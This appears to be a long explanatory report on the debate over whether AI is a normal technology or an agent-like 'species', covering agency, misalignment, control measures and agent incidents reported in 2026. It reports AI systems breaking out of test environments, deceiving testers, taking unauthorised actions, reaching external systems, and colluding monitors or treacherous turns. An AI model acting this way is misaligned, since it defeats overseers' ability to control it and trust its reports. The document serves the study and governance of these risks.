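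People also want results more than advice. Gwern writes that nobody wants directions for their own sake, because they want to arrive without having to drive. As an adviser improves, its users check it less and gradually lose the skill to do so. He thinks this happened under pressure in the American drone programme, where the air force struggled to find enough pilots and there were signs that human control was becoming a formality. He accepts that law and fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he expects the pressure to use them to remain.

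His other argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose just to report. So if it has enough data to learn when acting is useless, the best agent should at least match the best tool. Choosing what to do also helps a system learn. A medical trial that can stop once the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size, and a neural network does better when it can focus on the important parts of an image.

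This argument is weaker than it looks because it uses "action" for different things. A network that chooses which part of an image to examine gains no power over the world, and a developer can allow that without giving the program a bank account. Much of the knowledge in language models also came from predicting existing text, which involves no action in the world. The economic argument doesn't have this problem, since it concerns the actions that people worry about.

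*Tools want to become agents* goes further, arguing that a planner is itself a uniquely effective resource for the person using it, so the best plan may often be to let it act, though the person still has to accept that plan. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agency can appear even without anyone choosing it. They say that training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, so developers can't keep AI docile just by wanting to.

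In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the economic argument. They expect some companies to cut safety in order to compete. They say this has happened in many industries, including steamboats, mining, clothing factories and early aviation, because other people bore the cost of accidents and customers could not tell which products were safe. The race to cut safety ended once inspections, liability and labelling made companies pay for their own accidents. They think regulators can do the same for AI, one sector at a time. This is a good answer for airlines and hospitals, where regulators already have the power to punish. It is less reassuring about armed forces, which are central to Gwern's argument and which the essay leaves out.

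### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler disputed the assumption that the most capable AI must be one agent with its own goals. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He predicted that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, and that together they could do anything a general superintelligence could, including developing new services.

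Drexler's clearest example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text. He thinks optimising it harder would make it safer, because computing time spent on anything other than translation would count as waste. Self-improvement doesn't require an agent either. Some services can help engineers design better services, so the technology improves quickly without any system rewriting itself.

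Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's example of the patient. An AI adviser can rate each treatment by what would happen if the patient took it, and ignore how the advice will affect him. It then gains nothing by frightening him. Drexler warned that competition might still favour advisers whose messages are appealing but harmful.

He agrees with Gwern that people will hand over decisions where speed matters, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. But he thinks large decisions are different, because anything that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a leader can choose among them quickly. American nuclear strategy took decades to develop and still allows an immediate response, because people made the slow decisions in advance. Senior people also tend not to give up authority unless forced to.

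The chess player who always accepts the engine's move is a problem for this argument. A minister who chooses among options from an AI has real influence only if she can tell them apart or if the choice depends on her values. She doesn't need to predict the consequences better than the AI when the options involve a trade-off, such as lower taxes against shorter hospital queues, but her choice is a formality when one option is simply better than the others.

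Drexler wrote that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, that the same services would make such agents easier to build, and that people would probably build them unless someone prevented it. In 2023 he added that language models had made general agents easier to achieve than he had expected, though he still saw little reason to want one. Hospitals and engineering firms may have little reason, but an owner who wants a program to make money without supervision has an obvious one. Drexler himself singled out such money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem.

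### Four meanings of "agent"

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "tool" much more loosely than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky's tool never acts, while theirs may act for a long time without human approval, provided that people decide how much freedom it has and can withdraw that freedom. The 2025 essay never depended on the 2012 proposal, so the proposal's failure in the market does not refute the essay.

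*AGI isn't just a technology* treats agency as a spectrum, with chess programs near the bottom and humans at the top. But a system can have some of the properties of an agent without the others. A trading program, for example, acts thousands of times without approval, but its owners usually place tight limits on what it may do, and it pursues no long-term plan.

| An agent is a system that… | Do Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is like this? | Does it describe systems on sale in 2026? |
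|---|---|---|
| acts without step-by-step approval | No | Yes, including most coding agents when users allow it |
| pursues a goal over a long time | No, but they expect safety risks to limit how far companies go | Yes, for tasks that take a person hours |
| has aims nobody gave it | Yes, as a picture of AI in general; they treat cases as faults to engineer around | Disputed |
| belongs to a population that competes with people | Yes | No |

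The third row is easy to confuse with the second. Yudkowsky and Soares's website describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. People had told it to complete the test but not to break out, so it found its own means to a goal they had set. This behavior can be dangerous, and it challenges the idea that deployers decide how much freedom a system has. It is still different from pursuing an aim of its own from one task to the next.

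The fourth row does not follow from the others. Companies already run thousands of copies of one model at once, but the copies work for customers on computers that somebody pays for. They would become a population in the relevant sense if they could keep themselves running and make more copies without anyone's permission.

### How long AI can work unaided

The usual measure comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview,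 and warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

These figures describe how long the work would take a person, and the model may need much less time. They do not mean that a company can leave a model alone for 16 hours. A model fails half of the tasks at its limit, so it would complete three in a row only about one time in eight. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that researchers can score, unlike most office work.

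Records of actual use show more human involvement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The translation of Bun into Rust ran for 11 days, but Sumner watched it and changed the instructions when the copies of Claude went wrong. Systems on sale in 2026 can therefore pursue goals for hours, and for days with someone watching. A reader of the essay in April 2025 might have expected this to take much longer, but it doesn't contradict the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to keep growing.

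### The case for calling AI a species

People compared AI to a species before language models existed. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that a machine more intelligent than people would not be their tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Mustafa Suleyman revived it in a TED talk in April 2024, soon after he joined Microsoft to run its AI division. He said that people should think of AI as something like a new digital species because, unlike earlier tools, these systems speak our languages, see, remember, have something like personalities and can make simple plans. He asked the audience not to take the phrase too literally, but thought it would help people ask what limits to impose. He also said that the systems could act autonomously if people allowed it, which is close to Narayanan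 and Kapoor's own position. In August 2025 he wrote that companies should build AI for people and avoid making it seem like a person. So his comparison is mostly a claim about how AI will feel to its users, and he thinks designers can decide how strong that impression becomes.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, applies evolution to AI more literally. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) he argues that evolution can happen outside biology, because it requires only individuals that differ, descendants that resemble their predecessors, and differences that affect how many descendants there are. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that don't sell. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that replace human workers,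 gain influence and deceive people when that gives them an advantage. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on more modest systems loses business to one that doesn't.

Suppose that 99% of the agents in use ask for approval before taking risky steps and 1% never ask. If the ones that never ask spread 1.5 times as fast as the others in each generation of products, they will be in the majority after 12 generations, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and they started out outnumbered 99 to 1. But if accidents, lawsuits and fines mean that they spread only 0.9 times as fast, they will die out. The outcome depends on whether this number is above or below one. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will usually be below one, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. They also think regulators can lower it where the market does not. Hendrycks thinks it will usually be above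 one.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in 2024 that what he describes is closer to domestication. Farmers bred cattle and dogs for docility, and AI developers and buyers can likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market. They do agree with him that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without human supervision, they could evolve much as wild animals do and become a grave danger.

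Domestication is the better comparison for products that people choose and can inspect. It is less reassuring when breeders select for something other than docility, as they did with fighting dogs, or when a system learns to look docile during selection. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such failures, writing that one company might become so large that its mistakes would affect everyone, for example if a single agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them. They also mention an agent that escapes from an obscure company and copies itself. They propose decentralisation and resilience for the first risk and treat the second as misalignment.

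### Facts, designs and metaphors

Researchers can investigate some of the facts in this dispute, including whether companies that limit their agents lose customers to companies that don't, and whether training on longer tasks gives models aims that persist from one task to another. Evidence about how long models can work isn't relevant to either question. A model could work alone for a month on a task somebody gave it and still be a tool in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

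A larger part concerns designs that people have not yet settled on. A developer can decide separately whether an agent remembers earlier tasks, spends money, rents computers, starts copies of itself or changes its own permissions. An agent with all of these abilities would be much more like an animal in the wild than one with only the first two. The essay is most persuasive here, because nothing about intelligence forces a developer to grant them all. Developers can in principle withhold some, but Gwern's argument explains why many will be tempted not to, and a developer that does so alone would be at a disadvantage. A rule that binds every competitor would remove much of that disadvantage.

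The metaphor matters because it suggests who should be held responsible for what AI does. If AI is a tool, a court looks to its owner. If it is a species, governments may think about containing it or living alongside it, and its owner can more easily blame it. Programmable Mutter's Henry Farrell instead compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which are neither tools nor species. They are vast systems that process information, expand, and harm people without anyone having decided to harm them. Following Shalizi, he says they have drives, because "purpose" would make them sound too human. Drexler similarly writes of "tropisms", tendencies like a plant's growth towards light, which a collection of services could show without anything in it having a will.

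This helps with cases where many agents working for different owners produce a result that none of the owners wanted, as automated traders probably did in the Flash Crash. It would be pointless to blame one of the agents, and blaming a single owner would miss most of the cause. Regulators who halted trading when prices moved too far did not have to decide whether the programs were tools or agents. They could also require every running agent to have a registered owner who can switch it off. This requirement would put Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a tool into law and make it harder for agents to form the self-sustaining population that Hendrycks fears, although it would not stop an owner who wanted to stay hidden.

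## The paperclip machine and misalignment as an engineering problem

Being able to switch an AI system off only helps if someone notices in time that it has gone wrong. In the best-known story about this, which Bostrom told in a 2003 paper and again in *Superintelligence*, an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more with more money, influence and raw material, so it acquires them. Once nobody can stop it, it turns the world's resources into paperclips, including the resources people need to survive. It does this without any hostility to people, because its goal has no upper limit and gives it no reason to leave anything alone.

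In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot asked to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would immediately shut it down and have it redesigned. They think a system this foolish would never get access to the world's steel supply, because organisations give important work only to systems that have done well at less important work. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

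Small tasks are a good way to find common faults. Suppose a robot badly misreads one errand in a hundred. It has only a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of getting through 500 supervised errands without showing the fault. A fault that appears once in 10,000 errands would go unnoticed in the same trial about 95% of the time, so buyers need longer trials as the stakes rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment as a kind of unreliability. They separate it from accidents, in which a system malfunctions. A misaligned system does what somebody specified, but the specification left out something that mattered. They say the risk is greatest when developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to pursue a single objective over a long period, as with the boat that circled forever collecting points. They expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world,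 and want research on designs that are less prone to misalignment.

The robot that steals has misunderstood its owner, but Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI might understand perfectly well what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Such a machine would pay for the paperclips and stop at red lights for as long as breaking the rules would get it switched off. Good behaviour on errands is strong evidence that a system has common sense, but much weaker evidence that it will go on behaving well once it no longer expects to gain by it.

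### Careless release

Scott Alexander and his AI Futures Project colleagues doubt that organisations are as careful as the robot's owner. They again cite the July 2025 update that led X's chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". X had prompted Grok to avoid political correctness and, they say, had not checked whether it would take this too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor expected early tests to catch this kind of over-literal reading.

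Grok could do little except post text, and X withdrew it within hours. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's filter, which is supposed to catch failures in fairly harmless jobs. But the filter also requires that failure slows a system's promotion, and there is little sign that it did. X soon restored Grok. In the same month, despite this very public failure, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's developer, xAI. The contracts don't show that anyone gave Grok an important decision to make, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument.

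Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of cars and social media helps show where the filter can be trusted. When a car fails, investigators can usually trace the crash to the car, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have caused. Meanwhile, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If a robot steals, its owner sees the failure and knows what caused it, as with a car crash. But an AI adviser that gave millions of people slightly worse advice could pass every stage and keep being promoted.

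### Deception as an engineering problem

A paperclip machine might behave well only until it was strong enough to resist control, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this as "deceptive alignment", and accept that leading models already show some deception. People who hold the superintelligence worldview see deceptive alignment as a time bomb, because they expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to uncover its real goals. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on both before and after release.

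Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for confidence that deception can be detected. Testing for it is already a standard part of safety evaluations, and advances in AI improve the tools for doing so. Defenders can also look inside the system, although the two admit that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on how much developers invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

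Testers also have an advantage that the essay doesn't mention, which is that they can stage situations where a system seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, and repeat them as often as they like. If a deceptive system mistook one staged situation in a hundred for a real one, running 500 of them would expose it more than 99% of the time. A system therefore has to be extremely good at recognising tests before it can hide reliably. After catching a deceptive system, developers still have to correct the underlying fault. If they only retrain it until it passes, they may teach it to recognise the test.

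Staging works less well for situations that testers cannot imitate. Nobody can convincingly pretend to give a system control of a national power grid. If a system would misbehave only with that much power, no number of successful tests would reveal the danger. Alexander and his colleagues want to be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". People in that world could not learn from failure, because they could not recover from the first failure that mattered.

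Earned access offers a partial defence. A grid operator could let a system run one substation, then a town, then a region, so that no increase in its control is much larger than the last. A system waiting for a chance to cause harm would have to behave perfectly at every step, and its overseers would get more chances to catch it. This works only if the steps are small and people have time to check the results of each. A company that rushed a new model into every part of its business would lose most of the protection.

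According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, found that agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online, with "a heap of deception". The testers caught this deception, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of current systems. It is much weaker evidence about later ones, because testers can count only the deceptions they detect.

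### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misalignment, as against misuse, lie "downstream", in the places where a system's actions would do harm. They don't want safety to depend on detecting every deceptive model. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a criminal wrote the message alone or with a model. Financial controls and safety rules would hinder a machine that tried to buy up steelworks, just as they hinder a dishonest manager. Narayanan and Kapoor still credit alignment with making chatbots less offensive and fit to sell, and with deterring casual wrongdoers.

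Alexander and his colleagues also rely on control for a time. In one version of the future in their *AI 2027* scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But they disagree that control is enough without alignment. Besides making the comparison with Mossad, they argue that Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to keep defenders ahead of attackers by giving them powerful AI fails if the defenders' AI is misaligned too. They imagine the United States and China each using AI against the other, only for the two systems to ignore their orders and make a deal with each other. They concede that defence may be possible if some AI systems are aligned, but fear that alignment is so hard that none will be without a concerted effort.

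This problem is worse when the defences are similar. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three checks, each of which misses one such action in ten. If the checks fail independently, one action in a thousand gets through. If all three are copies of the same model and miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, so the second and third checks add nothing. If the models doing the checking cooperate with the attacker, every harmful action gets through.

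This favours older defences such as a bank's payment limit, which has no aims and can't collude. The simpler AI supervisors that Narayanan and Kapoor suggest are probably also less able to collude. But monitoring thousands of fast agents will often require a fairly capable AI, and whoever relies on it needs some assurance that it is on their side. Control therefore still requires alignment, at least of the AIs that do the monitoring.

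### An asteroid and a nuclear war

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they explain the term by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was already on its path, so unless someone diverted it, the true chance was either 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected epistemic uncertainty, meaning what the astronomers didn't know, and further measurements resolved it. When an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is "stochastic". It comes from events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would remove little of it.

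Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might be zero and researchers could determine whether it is. They put the paperclip machine in this category because it rests on testable assumptions about how AI systems work.

Alexander and his colleagues think the distinction is incoherent. In 2025, they note, a quarter of forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Counting past cases does not settle the matter. One nuclear conflict in the last 80 years gives a yearly chance of 1/80, or about 27% over 25 years, but that estimate would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war.

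Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction doesn't depend on how much forecasters disagree, so the spread of forecasts is less damaging than it looks. The 27% also falls between the two quartiles, which suggests that past cases give nuclear forecasters a rough anchor. AI forecasters have no such anchor, and Alexander and his colleagues grant that the AI case is harder. Their stronger point is that some decisive facts about nuclear war already exist but are unknown, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon. AI risk depends partly on future decisions by companies and governments, which no laboratory can measure today.

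So both risks are mixtures, which a simple formula can express:

P = q × r

Here q is the probability that the assumptions behind a disaster are true, and r is the probability of the disaster if they are true. For the asteroid, q was 2% and r was close to 100%. For nuclear war, q is 100%, because the weapons exist and a country has used them, so nearly all the uncertainty is about r. For the paperclip machine, q is the chance that advanced AI would pursue aims of its own and hide them, and r is the chance that people would then fail to stop it. Research can reduce the uncertainty about q, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but much of the uncertainty about r would remain.

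If people must decide now, only the probability of disaster, P, matters. If a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a disaster that would cost 100, a 2% risk justifies it whatever the source of the uncertainty, because the expected loss is 2. The source matters when people can wait for research. If research were sure to show in time whether the precaution was needed, they would pay for it only in the 2% of cases that needed it, at an average cost of 0.02. But if the answer arrives in time only with probability s, and any disaster otherwise comes first, waiting costs 2 − 1.98s on average, which is less than the cost of acting now only if s is above about 51%.

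Astronomers had seven years before the asteroid YR4 could arrive, and each measurement made its path clearer. Someone who fears a treacherous turn thinks the decisive evidence might come only with the disaster itself. Calling misalignment speculative is therefore a good argument for researching it, but an argument for delaying precautions only if the research is likely to finish before a disaster could happen.

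Alexander and his colleagues also compare Narayanan and Kapoor to people who underestimated COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan, from "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The base-raters were wrong. Alexander and his colleagues expect critics to say that they picked a convenient example and ignored scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. They reply that they are only asking people not to treat great uncertainty as safety.

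Alexander and his colleagues say that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes no explicit recommendation on speculative risks, and that they are inferring one. The essay does make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, and it supports measures that would help whichever view is right. It rejects restricting people's freedom because of speculative risks alone.

Alexander and his colleagues do find an inconsistency, though. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of social trust become far more important than catastrophic ones. But nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust, or even knows whether AI will increase or reduce it, so by the essay's own test that risk looks speculative too. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that past technologies have disrupted societies in similar ways,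 but that argument relies on precedent, and the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty adds little to it.

### The incidents of 2026

According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed by autumn 2026 that AI agents had reached external computer systems during internal testing or training. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

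These disclosures are hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, at least if deployment means release to customers. The agents had not yet earned access to anything important and were still in testing, the stage meant to protect everyone else from unproven systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied on 14 September in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They concede that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they gave too little weight to the jaggedness of AI's abilities, so they underestimated how fast it could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

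They still think the main remedy is control, meaning measures outside the model. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI hadn't used them. If so, the incident weakens their forecast about incentives more than their view of the engineering. They had predicted that market forces would push companies to keep AI under control. OpenAI had the money, the expertise and an obvious interest in avoiding a scandal, but it still fell short. Poor control during testing doesn't annoy customers, so the market gives a company little reason to fix it until an outsider is harmed.

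Their proposals follow from this diagnosis. They want:

- research on controlling more capable agents
- usable tools that put the known methods into practice
- changes inside companies to make sure that staff use those tools
- clear legal liability for what a company's agents do

They also suggest standards for how AI companies govern themselves, to slow frontier AI development. They think an extra dollar spent on control will do more good than one spent on alignment, which has received most of the attention and money.

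Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between two other groups. Many AI safety researchers see the incidents as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Many computer security specialists see ordinary negligence. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the specialists about OpenAI's responsibility, but they argue that 30-year-old security methods are not enough because control has to keep improving as agents do. In 2025 they warned that a compromise between the two worldviews was unlikely to work. Here they offer "a constructive middle ground" on practical measures, where compromise is easier because both groups can support the same measures for different reasons.

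Other people drew very different conclusions from the same events. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside researchers OpenAI brought in to investigate. She wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in a scenario where AI first takes over the company that built it. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called the systems inherently unpredictable. The programmer Simon Willison thought the real scandal was that the systems' creators weren't monitoring them.

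Narayanan and Kapoor read the incidents as support for their continuity hypothesis, which is roughly that problems will become visible while they are still small. The agents' behaviour became widely known when they were far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the reaction included inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

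This is a fair point against anyone who expected the first sign of trouble to be a catastrophe. But the public can react only to incidents it hears about, and clumsy agents are the most likely to get caught. NPR also reports that independent researchers found further incidents which, they say, OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. Continuity protects people only if companies disclose small failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) lists disclosure standards among the questions the incidents leave open.

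Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor largely about whether an agent outside its developer's control is dangerous in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety researchers assume that such an agent could do harm in endlessly many ways. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather identify each way and defend against it. They treat hacking as urgent because agents can do it from start to finish on their own, and they want similar investment against biological and military risks. Their approach works if the list of serious dangers is fairly short and defenders can complete it in time. Someone who expects AI to become much more inventive than people will doubt that people could write the list.

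Nguyen and colleagues argue that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" focus investigators on the model's behaviour rather than on the managers who designed its environment, which could give the company a defence. Narayanan and Kapoor's engineering view is less open to this complaint than most, because people investigating an engineering failure, such as a bridge collapse, don't look for intentions in the thing that failed. But their definition of misalignment, a system acting against its developer's intent, makes the developer sound like a bystander. Liability would correct that impression more effectively than a new word.

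Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is still unclear whether public anger will change how companies behave, and they treat the answer as a test of their framework's usefulness. The early signs are mixed. CBS News reports that Anthropic brought in METR researchers to help it understand what went wrong in its own evaluations, but also that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing their most advanced models to the public less than two months after news of the Hugging Face attack. Better evidence would be a company that held back a profitable model because it had failed a test, as the robot's owner would, when nobody outside was paying attention. Outsiders might never hear of such a decision unless the law required companies to report it.

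## Older works the thesis draws on

Much of the AI-as-normal-technology thesis is a claim that AI will follow patterns scholars have already found in other technologies. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite scholars they rely on, including Paul David on electricity, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the safety researcher Roel Dobbe. They say in a footnote to their AI as Normal Technology guide that they adapted the four stages from "classic diffusion-of-innovations theory". Other parts of the thesis resemble well-known works that the essay does not cite, but the resemblance shows only that the ideas already existed.

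### Why electricity took forty years

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, tried to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987, you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David pointed out that someone in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but productivity in American factories did not surge until after the First World War.

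In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors used them at first to turn the same kind of shafts, so the buildings and the order of work stayed the same. In the 1920s, more of them switched to "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required, on one floor, in lighter buildings that no longer had to support the shafts. They could also stop one department for repairs without stopping the whole plant.

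David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured the result. In the roughly three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a powerful technology pays off fully only after people reorganise their work.

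Electricity caused only part of the surge. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The war and then new laws cut this off, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% relative to prices, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, reports that economic historians attribute between a quarter and half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electrification.

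Damron's own results also complicate the essay's statement that factory owners found little gain in electricity at first. He collected reports from North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926 and followed individual cotton mills over time. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with mills that did not. Average wages also rose, but the best-paid workers gained most, and labour's share of output fell. If electricity paid off for the factories that had it, part of the forty-year delay came from factories that did not yet have it. Electricity supplied less than 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900. Some of the obstacles that held factories back are much weaker for AI:

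| What slowed electrification | Evidence | Does AI face the same obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners had already paid for another source of power | Damron found that steam-powered factories switched more readily than water-powered ones | Partly: firms have old software and records, but few have to replace a building |
| Switching was expensive | Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or individual owners | Less: a chatbot subscription is cheap, though a custom system is not |
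| The grid did not reach them | Being near a hydropower plant helped only within about 30 km | Hardly: most firms have the internet, though AI companies need new data centres |
| Owners had to reorganise the work | David and Wright link the largest gains to new factory layouts | Yes |

These differences are a reason to expect a shorter delay for AI. But AI also faces obstacles that motors did not, such as unpredictable mistakes and arguments over who should pay for them.

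The length of the delay also depends on when we start counting. Devine (1983) found that electric motors provided about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory. But cheap power from regional utilities only became widely available between 1914 and 1917, and the change took little more than a decade from then. If the gains from AI took forty years, they would arrive in about 2052 counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, or about 2062 counting from the release of ChatGPT.

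Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright conclude that a country that adopts a technology late can avoid many of the pioneer's mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor can also point to steam power, which spread slowly, and to computers, which raised American productivity growth noticeably only from the mid-1990s, and then for about a decade. But three or four technologies are a small sample for forecasting another. David and Wright warned in 1999 that history could show it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not how fast they would spread, because that depended on decisions people had yet to make. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress such human choices, so they have less reason than most to treat "decades" as a rule.

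### Diffusion theory has no clock

In an interview with the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan called the theory behind the four stages "well-established". The theory's best-known author is the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who wrote *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The essay does not name Rogers, but the guide's footnote calls the theory by the title of his book.

Rogers described adoption as a social process in which people learn from others like them. The number of users follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to convert. He called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters. He also wrote that an innovation spreads faster when it is clearly better than what it replaces, fits people's habits, is simple, is easy to try and has visible results.

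In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use this reasoning to argue against a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They say the chart captures curious early adopters, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. But the slowdown didn't last, and in October 2025 Sam Altman claimed 800 million weekly users.

Rogers's theory does not specify how long diffusion takes. In its founding study, published in 1943, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross traced the spread of hybrid seed corn among 259 Iowa farmers. All but two adopted it between 1928 and 1941, a short period by the essay's standards, although a farmer could test it only once a year. Chatbots are easier to try than seed corn, but their results are often less visible, because someone who gets medical or legal advice may never learn whether it was good. By Rogers's list, then, casual use should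 spread quickly and use for important decisions more slowly, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Writers usually trace the division into invention, innovation and diffusion to the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he argued that an invention has no economic importance until an entrepreneur puts it into practice. Later writers turned this into a sequence of stages, which other economists criticised because developers often return to the start after learning from users' experience. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid most of this problem by describing innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop.

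Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Schumpeter about who drives change. He thought new firms often drive it by replacing old ones, which he later called creative destruction. They mostly discuss existing organisations learning new habits. Narayanan told O'Reilly that software companies might one day generate a separate program for each client instead of selling everyone the same one, and that this would take decades. That timeline seems plausible if existing companies have to rebuild themselves. A new company that has never worked any other way could do it much sooner, although it would still need clients who could say what they wanted.

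### General-purpose technologies and national power

The essay calls AI a general-purpose technology without citing the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who explain why the benefits of such technologies arrive slowly. A better electric motor makes it more worthwhile to design new factory machines, and better machines make it more worthwhile to improve the motor. Motor makers and machine makers therefore benefit from each other's work without paying for it, and neither knows what the other will do next. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that an unaided market may innovate "too little, too late". This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments have to help for AI to be useful, for example by training workers and publishing data.

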